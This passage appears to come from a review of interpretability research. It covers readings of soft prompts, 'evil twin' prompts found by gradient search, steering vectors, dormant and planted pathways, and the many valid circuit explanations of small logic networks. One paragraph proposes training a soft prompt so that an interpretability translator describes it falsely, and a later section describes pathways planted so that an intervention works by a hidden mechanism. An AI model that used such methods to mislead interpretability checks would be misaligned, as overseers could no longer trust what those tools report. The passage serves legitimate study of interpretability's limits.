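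On held-out datasets, the translator named 80% of the correct classes (a recall of 0.80). Its F1 score, which also penalizes wrong names, was 0.68. For the prompt about musical instruments, it listed all five correct classes (piano, violin, guitar, flute and drum) but also three wrong ones (harp, cello and banjo). It may partly be inferring the topic and filling in likely classes, but it could only have got the topic from the soft prompt. Ordinary soft prompts therefore contain readable information that nearest-token projection misses.

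A second translator, which Kongsomjit and colleagues trained on a more varied set of 539 tasks, writes full instructions that are fluent even when they are wrong. For SST-5, which sorts film reviews into five grades, it wrote an instruction to label sentences as "INVITATION", "RETWEET" or "INFO". A reader could not tell from this instruction alone that it was wrong, whereas InSPEcT's failures are often obvious nonsense.

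Even a correct translation may leave out how the prompt works. For example, the unfair prompt for ranking job applicants that Khashabi and colleagues imagined could come from a task described as "rank applicants by merit", and so could a fair prompt. The translator's training would then reward the same text for both. Kongsomjit and colleagues acknowledge that their translator learns what the task is but not how the prompt solves it, and suggest training it on tasks built from known subtasks.

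The translator can name a task that the prompt does badly. One soft prompt was for sorting sentences into pity, empathy, compassion, mercy and sorrow. The translator named exactly those five classes, but the prompt's accuracy was only 41%. Kongsomjit and colleagues suggest that the prompt may contain the right instructions and the model may fail to carry them out. If so, the translation correctly describes what the prompt was for but poorly predicts what the model will do with it.

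Neither Ramati and colleagues nor Kongsomjit and colleagues report a test on deliberately wayward prompts, although both cite the waywardness result and use the same datasets. An easy test would take a prompt that sorts film reviews but projects to an instruction for another task, and check which task each method identifies. Both methods might do well, since neither relies on nearest tokens. A harder test would train a soft prompt with a penalty that pulls the *translator's* output towards a false description. The translator is a neural network, so gradient descent could adjust the prompt to produce that description. This may well work, because so many vectors are available for each task.

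### Readings used as prompts

One way to test a reading is to give it to the model in place of the soft prompt. Kongsomjit and colleagues tested the translator's full instructions this way on held-out tasks, scoring the model's answers by their overlap with the correct ones. The soft prompts averaged about 0.7 and the translations 0.22, or 32% of the soft prompts' score. InSPEcT's readings scored 13% of what the soft prompts did.

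The 32% is less poor than it looks, because the true instructions scored only 0.236 on the training tasks. Even a perfect description of the task would probably keep only about a third of the soft prompt's performance, since soft prompts learn from hundreds of examples and can pick up details of the expected answers that the instructions omit. However, the 0.22 comes from translating each prompt ten times and keeping the version that did best on training examples. Without this selection, the score was 0.18.

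A useful translation of a soft prompt into words might also depend little on the soft prompt itself. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* tests this with soft prompts for finding objects in images. A model with the soft prompt described the training images and then condensed the descriptions into a written instruction. This instruction scored 12.5 on a standard measure of detection accuracy, compared with 12.2 for an instruction produced the same way without the soft prompt. The soft prompt helped on ten datasets and hurt on the other ten. Kongsomjit and colleagues compared their translations with a generic prompt that gave no information about the task, but a stricter control would use translations of soft prompts for other tasks.

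A reading can describe a task correctly and still fail this kind of test if it doesn't include an instruction to do it. For AGNews, where the task is to sort news into world, sports, business and technology, InSPEcT produced "World, Technology, Sports, Business, Entertainment". This lists all four classes and one extra, but using it as a prompt gave 8.4% accuracy, compared with 95% for the soft prompt. Random guessing among the four classes would get about 25%, so the model presumably wasn't answering with class names.

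### New words that a model defines

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) apply the test to new words in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, and call it *plug-in evaluation*. They add a word to the vocabulary of a frozen model, Gemma 3 4B, and train only its embedding, so that "Give me a ___ answer" produces a certain kind of response. The word is in effect a one-vector soft prompt inside a sentence.

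They then ask the model what the word means. One version asks for synonyms. Another asks twelve open questions, and a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condenses the answers into a long description. The table shows how much of the difference between ordinary responses and the training examples each one reproduced. Figures above 100% mean the effect was stronger than in the training examples.

| Type of response | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
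|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions scored almost as well as the words themselves, but a description can score well without being accurate. For the word that produces wrong answers, the description is an instruction to reply with a random word or string of characters, to refuse, or to make spelling mistakes. A random string has little in common with an intentionally incorrect answer except that both are wrong, but it scores well because the test measured only wrongness.

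Some of the synonyms look unrelated to the behaviour they produce. In an early experiment, Hewitt and colleagues asked a model for synonyms of a new word that produces one-sentence answers, and its list included "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. They call such words *machine-only synonyms*. "Lack" correctly predicts what the models will do, but a person who read it as the meaning of the new word would not guess that the new word affects the length of answers.

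Other synonyms may reflect the embedding that training started from, as the nearest tokens of soft prompts often do. The learned word for short answers started with the embedding of "accurate", and the model gave "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical" as its synonyms. Asking for an exact answer might well shorten the response even if "exact" had nothing to do with the learned word. Comparing the model's synonyms with ordinary synonyms of the starting word would help to show whether they come from that word or from what the embedding learned in training, though "lack" would still be hard to explain by the starting word.

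## Unintelligible word sequences that act like ordinary prompts

A prompt learned by searching only among real tokens is always text, but the text can be unintelligible, like the prompts that Patel and colleagues found. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) took ordinary English prompts and searched for other token sequences that make a model respond in much the same way. For "Describe the star formation process", they found a string that starts with "Produ bund" and ends with "of stars efect". They call such strings *evil twins*.

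### Measuring sameness

Their measure of similarity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write P(d) for the probability of a continuation d after the original prompt, and Q(d) for its probability after the twin. Then:

KL = sum over all d of P(d) · log(P(d) / Q(d))

Suppose the model can only answer "yes" or "no", and it answers "yes" 80% of the time after the original prompt. If it answers "yes" 60% of the time after the twin, the divergence is 0.8·log(0.8/0.6) + 0.2·log(0.2/0.4), or about 0.09. If it answers "yes" 99% of the time after the twin, the divergence is 0.43, even though 60% and 99% are about equally far from 80%. The measure heavily penalizes a twin that nearly rules out an answer the original prompt allows. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

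There are too many possible continuations to sum over, so Melamed and colleagues sampled 100 continuations of each original prompt and averaged log(P/Q) over them. They searched with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which repeatedly uses gradients to pick promising replacements for single tokens, tries a batch of them, and keeps the one that makes the 100 continuations most probable. The basic form of the search doesn't reward readable text.

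### How close the matches are

The main experiment used Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, and 100 prompts from Alpaca, a collection of instructions. For comparison, Melamed and colleagues showed GPT-4 the same continuations and asked it to guess the prompt.

| Original prompt | GPT-4's guess | KL of guess | KL of twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the star formation process. | What leads to the creation of new stars? | 16.3 | 4.4 |
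| Name two ways to aerate soil. | How can I aerate soil in my garden? | 19.4 | 3.7 |
| Create a data model for a driver on a car-sharing platform | A request for an example of such a model | 15.9 | 1.6 |

The twin came closer than GPT-4's guess to the original for 92% of the prompts when the search started from that guess, and for 54% when it started from arbitrary tokens.

The guesses mean nearly the same as the originals but score badly, so KL divergence doesn't measure only similarity of meaning. It also reflects differences in length, style and format. The guess about soil, for instance, doesn't ask for *two* ways.

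The twins are not especially close either. With natural logarithms, a divergence of 4.4 means that a typical continuation of the original prompt is about 80 times less probable after the twin. Over a continuation of 100 tokens, each token would be about 4% less probable on average, compared with 15% for GPT-4's guess about stars. Melamed and colleagues say that twins "provably elicit similar behavior", citing Pinsker's inequality, which limits the difference between the two prompts' probabilities for any set of continuations to √(KL/2). At 4.4 this limit is 1.48, but two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so the limit rules nothing out. Some searches also failed. For the prompt "I started eating healthier", the best string had a divergence of 17.7.

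### Transfer between models

Melamed and colleagues gave the 100 strings found on Vicuna-7B to other models and had GPT-4 rate, on a scale of 1 to 3, how well each response answered the original prompt. Gemini Pro got the top rating for 75 strings, Vicuna-7B itself for 71, GPT-4 for 62 and Claude 3 Haiku for 36, so the strings often lost little effectiveness on another model. This test is looser than KL divergence because a response can answer the prompt without matching the original distribution.

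They also measured transfer by KL divergence in Pythia, a family of models that differ only in size. Strings found on the smallest model (70 million parameters) had an average divergence of 13.3 on that model and 28.5 on the largest one tested (6.9 billion). Strings found on the largest model averaged 19.7 on that model and between 18.0 and 24.7 on the smaller ones.

The strings transfer between models, which suggests that they don't depend only on one model's quirks. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) may offer part of the explanation. It reports that different models' activations partly align even on lists of made-up words, with a similarity score of 0.31, compared with 0.38 for lists of real words. A simpler explanation is that the strings still contain words that any model would recognize.

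### Ordinary meaning in the strings

Many twins contain words related to the original prompt, often in several languages. The twin for "Name two ways to aerate soil" includes "aerate soil", "ways" and "két", which is Hungarian for "two". English words may be left over from GPT-4's guess, but that can't explain the related words in strings that started from arbitrary tokens. For "When were atomic weapons first used?", one of these strings begins with the Spanish for "when" and also includes "nuclear" and most of the Russian for "used". The search optimized only the probability of the sampled continuations, and words related to the topic apparently raised it.

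Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, examined such strings token by token. They had Pythia-6.9B continue passages from Wikipedia, always choosing the most probable next token, then searched for ten-token strings that produced exactly the same continuation, and found 208. Unlike KL divergence, this test requires an exact match on one short continuation (about eight tokens) and does not measure any others.

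Seventy-three percent of the strings contained at least one token that could be deleted without changing the continuation. Those strings lost 2.6 tokens on average, so about a fifth of all tokens were unnecessary. Digits, punctuation and scraps of code made up 47% of the deleted tokens and 24% of the remaining tokens. The last token could almost never be deleted, and it usually led into the continuation as naturally as in ordinary text.

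Rakotonirina and colleagues then replaced each remaining token with each of 10,000 common ones. Some tokens were *fillers*, which hundreds of unrelated tokens could replace without changing the continuation, but which could not be deleted. Others were *keywords*, which had few such substitutes, often related in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland" or "Iran" for "Tehran". In one string, changing "Phoenix" to "Toronto" changed the continuation from "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada". Only about 3% of replacements changed a single word of the continuation. In those cases, the replacement token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the word it displaced 59% of the time, not much better than chance.

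Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete even more of the original passages, removing 61% of the tokens on average without changing the continuation. What remained often read like a telegram. The twins seem less strange given that much of an ordinary prompt is also unnecessary. The deletions also show that reproducing one short continuation requires little text.

In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can extract facts from garbled text. They shuffled the words of short passages, inserted exclamation marks, and then changed tokens until two small models could translate the result back into the original. They gave these strings to five other models, including GPT-4o, and asked questions about them in plain English.

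| Passage | Invented facts | Simple maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 88% |
| Garbled by the search | 80% | 54% |
| Only shuffled, with exclamation marks | 54% | 27% |

The models could answer many questions from text that looks like noise, and the search preserved far more than shuffling did. But the strings kept many of the original words. The garbled version of a problem about starfish, for example, still has "starfish", "seastar", "arms" and all three numbers. When Duan and colleagues barred the original words, results were much worse. Their search also rewarded strings that models could translate back, while the search for evil twins rewards only the right continuations. Unintelligible text can therefore carry ordinary content, but a given twin may carry much less of it than these strings do.

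### Same continuations, different responses to changes

When an unintelligible prompt and an ordinary one produce matching continuations, that shows only how the model responds to those exact prompts. If the two worked the same way, their continuations should also match after similar changes to both.

Melamed and colleagues found that replacing one token with a marker for "unknown" generally altered the behaviour of twins more than that of the originals, which counts against the idea that most of a twin is padding. Rakotonirina and colleagues found many harmless replacements, but they tried thousands of substitutes and checked only one continuation. When Melamed and colleagues shuffled the tokens, twins were less sensitive to order than the originals on Pythia, Phi-2 and Gemma, more sensitive on Mistral, and not clearly different on Vicuna.

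Three of the same researchers studied deletion in a follow-up, *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025). They used 17 open models and trained another, whose tokens are all whole words, on simple children's stories. Its twins were still unintelligible. For "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass.", the search found a string that begins "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles" and ends "waved glanced dancers."

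| Rank by effect of deletion | Original | KL change | Twin | KL change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | full stop | 14.80 | full stop | 16.23 |
| 2 | "Tom" | 7.65 | "Bee" | 2.75 |
| 3 | "played" | 2.13 | "dancers" | 0.74 |

The twin contains "Tom" as well, but deleting it there has at most a tenth of the effect that it has in the original. The same word does different work in two prompts with similar continuations. (The match was again loose: the researchers kept twins with a divergence of up to 10, and on this model only 2,043 of 5,000 searches got that far.)

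These tests don't show that the twin has a different meaning. Deletions would also affect two ordinary paraphrases differently, since their words differ. A more informative test would add the same text to both prompts, such as "Answer in French", and check whether the continuations still match. Context seems to matter. Duan and colleagues found that a model's activations for a garbled passage became more like those for the original once a question about the passage followed. They warn that the garbled and original passages might behave differently in an unrelated context.

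Twins and natural prompts also differ inside the models. In the 2025 follow-up, a simple classifier could tell them apart using a small part of the activations at the last token. The same kind of classifier was close to chance at telling natural prompts from random ones, so the first was probably not just detecting garbled text. The researchers also converted the activations at each layer into predictions of the next token. In the instruction-tuned models, the predictions for a twin and its natural prompt were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle and became similar again in the last few.

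Some internal difference between a prompt and its twin was to be expected. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, for standard language models with randomly chosen starting weights, two different prompts almost never give exactly the same activation at the last token. This applies to paraphrases as much as to twins, so a difference in activations alone doesn't mean the model is doing something different. The classifier and the layer-by-layer comparison are better evidence because they show a consistent difference between the two kinds of prompt.

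### Requiring readable text

Since real words aren't enough, one could also require fluent sentences. Melamed and colleagues tried this in 2023 by adding a reward for fluency. The resulting strings had fewer odd characters, but for 70% of prompts, strings produced without the reward matched the original better. Removing about 15,000 tokens that don't occur in English text didn't significantly change how well the strings matched, and they were still garbled.

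Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026) argue in *BayesPrompt* that searches produce gibberish because the problem has too many solutions. Maximizing only the probability of the answer given the question does not favor sensible questions. They add a *prior*, which is the probability that a language model gives to the question itself, and sample questions for which both probabilities are high. The sampled questions are much more readable but often differ from the original. For the answer "Roger Federer", the original question was about who had won the most Wimbledon singles titles, while the sampled one was about an award for the best men's player in 2018.

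Making the questions more readable can't fix this, because different questions can have the same answer. In the paper's data, "Sebastian Vettel" is the listed answer both to a question about a 2018 race and to one about the youngest Formula 1 champion. The prior is an assumption that helps choose among solutions, like requiring the two-weight network's weights to be equal and positive. It is reasonable if a person wrote the original question, but if a search produced the prompt, there may be no sensible question to recover.

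A fluent prompt may work for reasons other than what it says. Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, searched for readable instructions that avoid any mention of the task, for example by describing a persona or a ritual. Over seven benchmarks, these gave Qwen3.5-27B an average accuracy of 73.2%, compared with 68.0% for prompts optimized with the task in mind. The result is less surprising because the model also sees each question and the prompts still include an instruction to answer. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, prompts made mostly of gibberish did as well as the readable ones (55.2% and 54.4%), so the readable wording can't explain the accuracy. Readable wording did matter when the aim was to make the model always choose the first option. Readable prompts about coming first achieved this 99.7% of the time, compared with 56.7% for gibberish.

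## Different steering vectors with the same effect

A soft prompt changes a model's input, while a *steering vector* changes its activations directly. At a chosen layer, the researcher replaces the activation h with h + αv, where v is the steering vector and α sets its strength. The later layers then run as usual.

Researchers usually compute a steering vector from just pairs of contrasting prompts. For *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) wrote 50 pairs in which one prompt asks for a polite response and the other for a rude response on the same subject. They recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt, subtracted the rude prompt's activation from the polite prompt's in each pair, and averaged the differences to get a politeness vector. If two polite prompts give activations (2, 1) and (4, 1), and their rude counterparts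 give (1, 1) and (3, 1), the steering vector is (1, 0).

Researchers often name a steering vector after the contrast between the prompts used to compute it, for example "the politeness direction" or "the honesty direction". This name is an interpretation, which they test by checking whether adding the vector makes the model's responses more polite or more honest. The method gives only one vector for a given set of prompts, but other vectors may pass the same test.

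### The null-space argument

Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that infinitely many steering vectors have the same effect. Adding a steering vector v to an activation, scaled by a small number α, changes the output by roughly α·J·v, where J is the *Jacobian*, a table of how fast each output changes with each number in the activation. The *null space* of J is the set of vectors v₀ for which J·v₀ = 0. Adding any of these to v leaves the estimated change the same, because J·(v + v₀) = J·v + 0.

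Suppose the activation has two numbers and the output is their sum, which measures the model's preference for polite words. Then J = [1 1]. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) each raise the output by 1. They are at right angles, but their difference, (1, −1), is in the null space of J. The vectors (5, −4) and (−2, 3) also raise the output by 1.

We can't tell from the outputs which of these is the politeness direction, but the activations can help. In the example above, the second number was 1 for every prompt, polite or rude, so the vector (0, 1) makes responses more polite by changing a number that doesn't normally vary with politeness. Activations can also be misleading. If a third number differed between polite and rude prompts but the later layers ignored it, the recipe would still include it in the steering vector, even though it wouldn't affect the responses.

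It isn't clear how large the null space is in a real model. J has a row for each token in the vocabulary (about 50,000) and a column for each number in the activation (about 4,000). A matrix with more rows than columns may have only the zero vector in its null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath reply that a model's outputs vary in far fewer than 4,000 ways, so many directions should have almost no effect. But a direction with a small effect is not in the null space, and its effect grows with α. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) checked GPT-2 Small and found no direction after layer 8 that leaves all later components unaffected.

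Venkatesh and Kurapath's second argument relies on the same freedom that lets us insert Q and its inverse into the two-weight network. Using that freedom would change both the steering vector and the network, so it doesn't provide a second vector for the researcher's actual model.

### Random vectors in two models

Their experiments used a middle layer of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each trait, they compared the steering vector v with v plus a random vector orthogonal to it. They generated ten responses to each of 100 new prompts and scored them from 0 to 1, mainly by looking for marker words. The table shows results for ten random vectors per trait. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, and values below 0.2 are usually considered negligible.

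| Model | Trait | Cohen's d | Correlation of scores | Random vector alone, relative to v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Formality | 0.08 | 0.29 | 100.4% |
| Qwen | Politeness | 0.09 | 0.41 | 100.6% |
| Qwen | Humour | 0.07 | 0.04 | 100.5% |
| Llama | Formality | 0.10 | 0.19 | 96.8% |
| Llama | Politeness | 0.09 | 0.35 | 100.4% |
| Llama | Humour | 0.12 | 0.02 | 95.9% |

Venkatesh and Kurapath conclude that the vectors are interchangeable, but the last column suggests a different explanation. Under the null-space argument, a vector from the null space has no effect on its own, yet here random vectors did as well as the steering vector. The rest of the linear theory can't explain this either. A random vector is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, and to first order opposite vectors have opposite effects, so random vectors should have no effect on average. The simplest explanation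 is that the percentages compare raw scores and that neither kind of vector changed the scores much.

The correlations are also a problem, because Venkatesh and Kurapath expected equivalent vectors to give highly correlated scores, and the highest correlation was 0.41. They call their scoring a conservative test because vectors that score differently must really differ. That is true, but to show equivalence they need vectors that score the same to have the same effect, and two sets of responses can differ in many ways that a search for marker words would miss.

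A vector can also be orthogonal to another without being in the null space, as (0, 1) is to (1, 0) in the toy example. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) provides better evidence that real models have several vectors for one behaviour. It reports refusal directions that are orthogonal but still affect each other in later layers. Orthogonal vectors may therefore be two ways of changing the same thing, just as changing either of two numbers changes their sum.

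### When equivalent vectors come apart

The null-space argument uses slopes, which describe only small changes from one starting point. Suppose the second number in the toy example counts only up to 2, so that the output is h1 + min(h2, 2). Starting from (0, 0), the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) both raise the output by 1 at strength 1. At strength 5, the first raises it by 5 and the second by only 2. On a new prompt with activation (0, 3), the second vector doesn't change the output at any positive strength.

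Venkatesh and Kurapath's definition requires equivalent vectors to give the same output for every prompt and every strength, but their proof shows something weaker. For v₀ to have no effect on the output for any prompt, even to first order, it must be in the null space of every prompt's Jacobian, and each new prompt may rule out some candidates.

New prompts can therefore help to identify the vector. If a vector (a, b) must raise the output by 1 on both of the prompts above, then a + b = 1 and a = 1, so only (1, 0) is left. This is a simple case of one of four conditions under which Venkatesh and Kurapath say that steering vectors become identifiable, up to their scale and order:

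- The researcher observes the same trait in several contexts, where the true signal stays the same and misleading correlations change.
- The underlying traits are statistically independent and not normally distributed, and they combine linearly in the activations.
- The true vector has few non-zero numbers, and the researcher measures enough different outputs.
- The vectors at successive layers have a known relationship to one another.

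These conditions help only if they hold in the model, and sometimes they aren't enough. In the toy example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have one non-zero number, so preferring vectors with few non-zero numbers doesn't rule out either one. Venkatesh and Kurapath leave a full test of the four conditions to future work.

For formality, the scores for v and for v plus a random vector differed by less than 0.023 at strengths of 0, 0.5, 1 and 2. But the paper also describes these differences as less than 2.5% of the score, which implies scores of about 0.9 out of 1. With so little room for responses to become more formal, even quite different vectors might score the same.

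They tested only one layer in each model. The Jacobian is different at other layers, so there is no reason to expect the same two vectors to be equivalent there. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that a change can alter the computations in later layers and still leave the final output untouched. In the toy example, swapping (1, 0) for (0, 1) leaves the sum the same but alters anything the network computes from the first number alone.

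### Dormant pathways

A vector can have the right effect on every prompt even if the network doesn't normally use it. Makelov and colleagues showed this for a related intervention, which takes the part of an activation that lies along one direction in one run of the model and copies it into another run.

Their toy network turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x). The output is 0 times the first number plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third, which equals x. The input therefore reaches the output only through the third number. The first number is *disconnected* because it copies the input but cannot affect the output. The second could affect the output, but it is *dormant* because it is 0 for every input.

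With input 1, the hidden numbers are (1, 0, 1). Suppose we replace the part along the direction (1, 1, 0) with the same part from a run with input 5. The first two numbers add up to 1 in one run and 5 in the other, so the intervention adds 4, split equally between them. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5, even though the third number, which normally carries the signal, hasn't changed.

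They found something similar in GPT-2 Small. The model had to supply "Mary" at the end of sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave something to". They used gradient descent to find a direction that represents which name came first, once in a block of neurons in layer 8 (its MLP) and once in the *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They measured how much of the correct name's lead over the wrong one disappeared when they copied in activations from a sentence with the names in the opposite order. A result above 100% means that the wrong name was ahead on average.

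| What they copied | Neurons in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The layer has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations are disconnected from its output. Most of the learned direction's effect depended on them. Copying *all* the neurons' activations slightly increased the correct name's lead. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. For the direction in the residual stream, by contrast, removing the part that doesn't affect three important attention heads made little difference.

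Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who had developed the search method, disagreed with this interpretation. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) applies the same test to the third number in the toy network, which is supposed to carry the signal. Copying that number changes the output from 1 to 5. But the direction (0, 0, 1) also has a part in the null space of the output weights, and without that part the output reaches just 1.8. Only 20% of the effect remains, so the test would reject the correct explanation.

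They also note that the direction in the layer 8 neurons changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components contribute to the answer, so one that removes nearly half the lead still matters. More broadly, Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". They judge an explanation by how well it predicts the model's behaviour under interventions, and a network can implement one function in more than one way. For instance, x − x + x can be seen as copying either the first x or the last.

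They are right about the toy network, where Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the hidden axes makes the "illusory" direction take the role of the faithful one. But a choice of axes can't explain why copying the whole activation in GPT-2 failed. Unless two opposite signals happen to cancel out in that layer, which Makelov and colleagues consider unlikely, the rest of the model doesn't get information about which name came first from the layer's ordinary activity.

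When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, their direction changed the answer in about 70% of cases in the residual stream and 4% in the neurons, close to the original figures. They disagreed with the original paper about what a successful intervention is evidence for. Such an intervention shows that the direction *can* control the answer, but we need other evidence to show that the network normally uses it.

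### Planted pathways

Grant and colleagues showed that the problem can affect steering vectors made by the usual method. They built a small network that answers A if any of three units is active. Natural A inputs activate the first or second unit, and no natural input activates the third. They then took the average difference between A and B activations as a steering vector and added it to the activations for two B inputs. Both answers changed to A, one through the first unit and the other only through the third.

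In an extended version, the third unit and a signal from the context both contribute to another answer, C. A context signal of 0.9 is normally too weak to produce C, but when it is present, the intervention that gave A in a neutral context gives C instead. A steering vector could therefore pass every test in one setting and fail in another.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways are inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off shows which interventions depend on them. On a task with "he" and "she", gradient descent readily found the pathways that worked by pushing neurons outside their normal range, and these supplied most of the effect in 81% to 100% of successful interventions. On a task about singular and plural verbs, they did so in at most 7% of successful interventions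 in GPT-2, but in 17% to 76% in the larger models. Because the pathways were planted, these results don't show how often interventions depend on such pathways in ordinary models.

Checking whether the altered activation looks normal doesn't help much. On the pronoun task, interventions that worked through a planted pathway tended to produce activations closer to natural ones than interventions that worked through the model's own mechanism did. A better check is to hold every later neuron within its natural range and see whether the effect disappears.

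Liu and Chen applied this check to the original models, which had no planted pathways. At most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on neurons outside their normal range. For vectors made from average differences, at up to five times the natural strength, at most 0.2% did. This is reassuring for ordinary steering vectors, but the tasks were simple and the check can miss unnatural pathways. It caught 80% to 94% of successes through planted pathways that pushed neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unnatural.

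Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. When Liu and Chen excluded the directions that most obviously carried the signal from the search, 49 of the 154 successes on the verb task depended on out-of-range neurons. These may be natural cases of a dormant pathway, but because nothing was planted in the model, there is no switch that could confirm it. Later layers may also have compensated for the neurons that the check held in place.

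## A small logic network with thousands of valid explanations

A large language model has too many possible explanations to list, so Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate explanation. Most of these networks compute Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. The main example is XOR ("exclusive or"), which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

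The XOR network passes two inputs through two hidden layers of three neurons each to a single output. An explanation had to specify which logic gates the network computes, such as AND and OR, and where in the network it computes them. More than 45,000 explanations of this one network passed the usual tests.

### Finding a circuit, then interpreting it

Interpretability researchers mostly follow one of two strategies. In the strategy that Méloux and colleagues call *where-then-what*, researchers first look for a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what it computes. To test a circuit, they run it without the rest of the network and measure its *circuit error*, which is how much its outputs differ from the full network's. A perfect circuit has no error on any of the four possible inputs.

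The XOR network has 2·3 + 3·3 + 3·1 = 18 connections, so there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 ways to choose which ones to keep. In about 10,600 of these, every remaining neuron receives an input and can affect the output.

The next step is to interpret the circuit's neurons as gates, which requires a mapping from each neuron's activations to 0 or 1. The mapping must be *consistent*, so that for every input, the gates give the same values as the mapped activations. Suppose a circuit ends with two neurons, h1 and h2, and its output is 2·(h1 − h2):

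| Inputs | h1 | h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

As with the neuron that adds two inputs, h1 and h2 can each be an OR gate (if any value above 0 counts as "true") or an AND gate (if only 1 does). They can't both be OR gates, because (0, 1) and (1, 1) would then give the same pair of values, and no final gate could output 1 for the first and 0 for the second. They can't both be AND gates either, because (0, 0) and (0, 1) would then give the same pair. But h1 can be OR and h2 AND, or the other way around, and both readings are consistent. In both cases the final gate computes "OR but not AND", which is XOR.

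### Proposing an algorithm, then locating it

The other strategy, *what-then-where*, starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for parts of the network that match its variables. To test a match with an *interchange intervention*, the researcher runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and copies the activations that supposedly represent one variable from the source run into the base run. The researcher then makes the same swap in the algorithm, and its output should agree with the network's. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) defines *interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA, as the proportion of these swaps for which the two outputs agree.

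This test can distinguish between the two interpretations of h1 and h2. With (0, 0) as the base and (0, 1) as the source, copying h1 from the source changes it from 0 to 0.6 while h2 stays at 0. The output becomes 2·(0.6 − 0) = 1.2, which counts as 1 if the cut-off is 0.5.

If h1 is the OR gate, the swap changes OR from 0 to 1 and leaves AND at 0. The algorithm then outputs 1, as the network does. If h1 is the AND gate, the swap changes nothing, because AND is 0 for both inputs, and the algorithm wrongly outputs 0. With four possible bases and four possible sources, there are 16 ways to swap h1. The algorithm matches the network in all 16 when h1 is treated as OR, an IIA of 100%, but in only 6 when it is treated as AND, an IIA of 38%.

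An interchange can therefore rule out an interpretation that is consistent on every ordinary input. IIA is the stricter test here because it checks the interpretation's predictions for combinations of activations that the four inputs never produce.

How hard it is for an algorithm to match a network depends on which mappings between them the researcher allows. Méloux and colleagues searched a limited set of mappings, but a later proof shows that if a mapping can be any function, an algorithm can match an unrelated network.

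### The counts

Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits in the XOR network, less than 1% of the roughly 10,600 candidates without dead ends. Each perfect circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of about 45,500.

The what-then-where strategy gave fewer explanations but still no unique one. For just two candidate algorithms, it found 159 mappings that had an IIA of 100% and were minimal, meaning they used no more of the network than necessary.

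As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of minimal mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations but didn't remove the problem. Perhaps neurons that are needed for other gates leave fewer alternative ways to compute XOR. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, which also studies small networks trained on Boolean tasks, supports this idea. It reports that simpler tasks and wider hidden layers both lead to more redundant circuits. Methods that push a network to use fewer connections were only weakly linked to uniqueness.

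XOR has only four possible inputs, so a circuit needs to get only four answers right, which may make XOR seem a bad test case. To check that the problem wasn't limited to logic gates, Méloux and colleagues also searched part of a network that classifies handwritten digits and found 3,209 valid circuits there.

### How many are real rivals?

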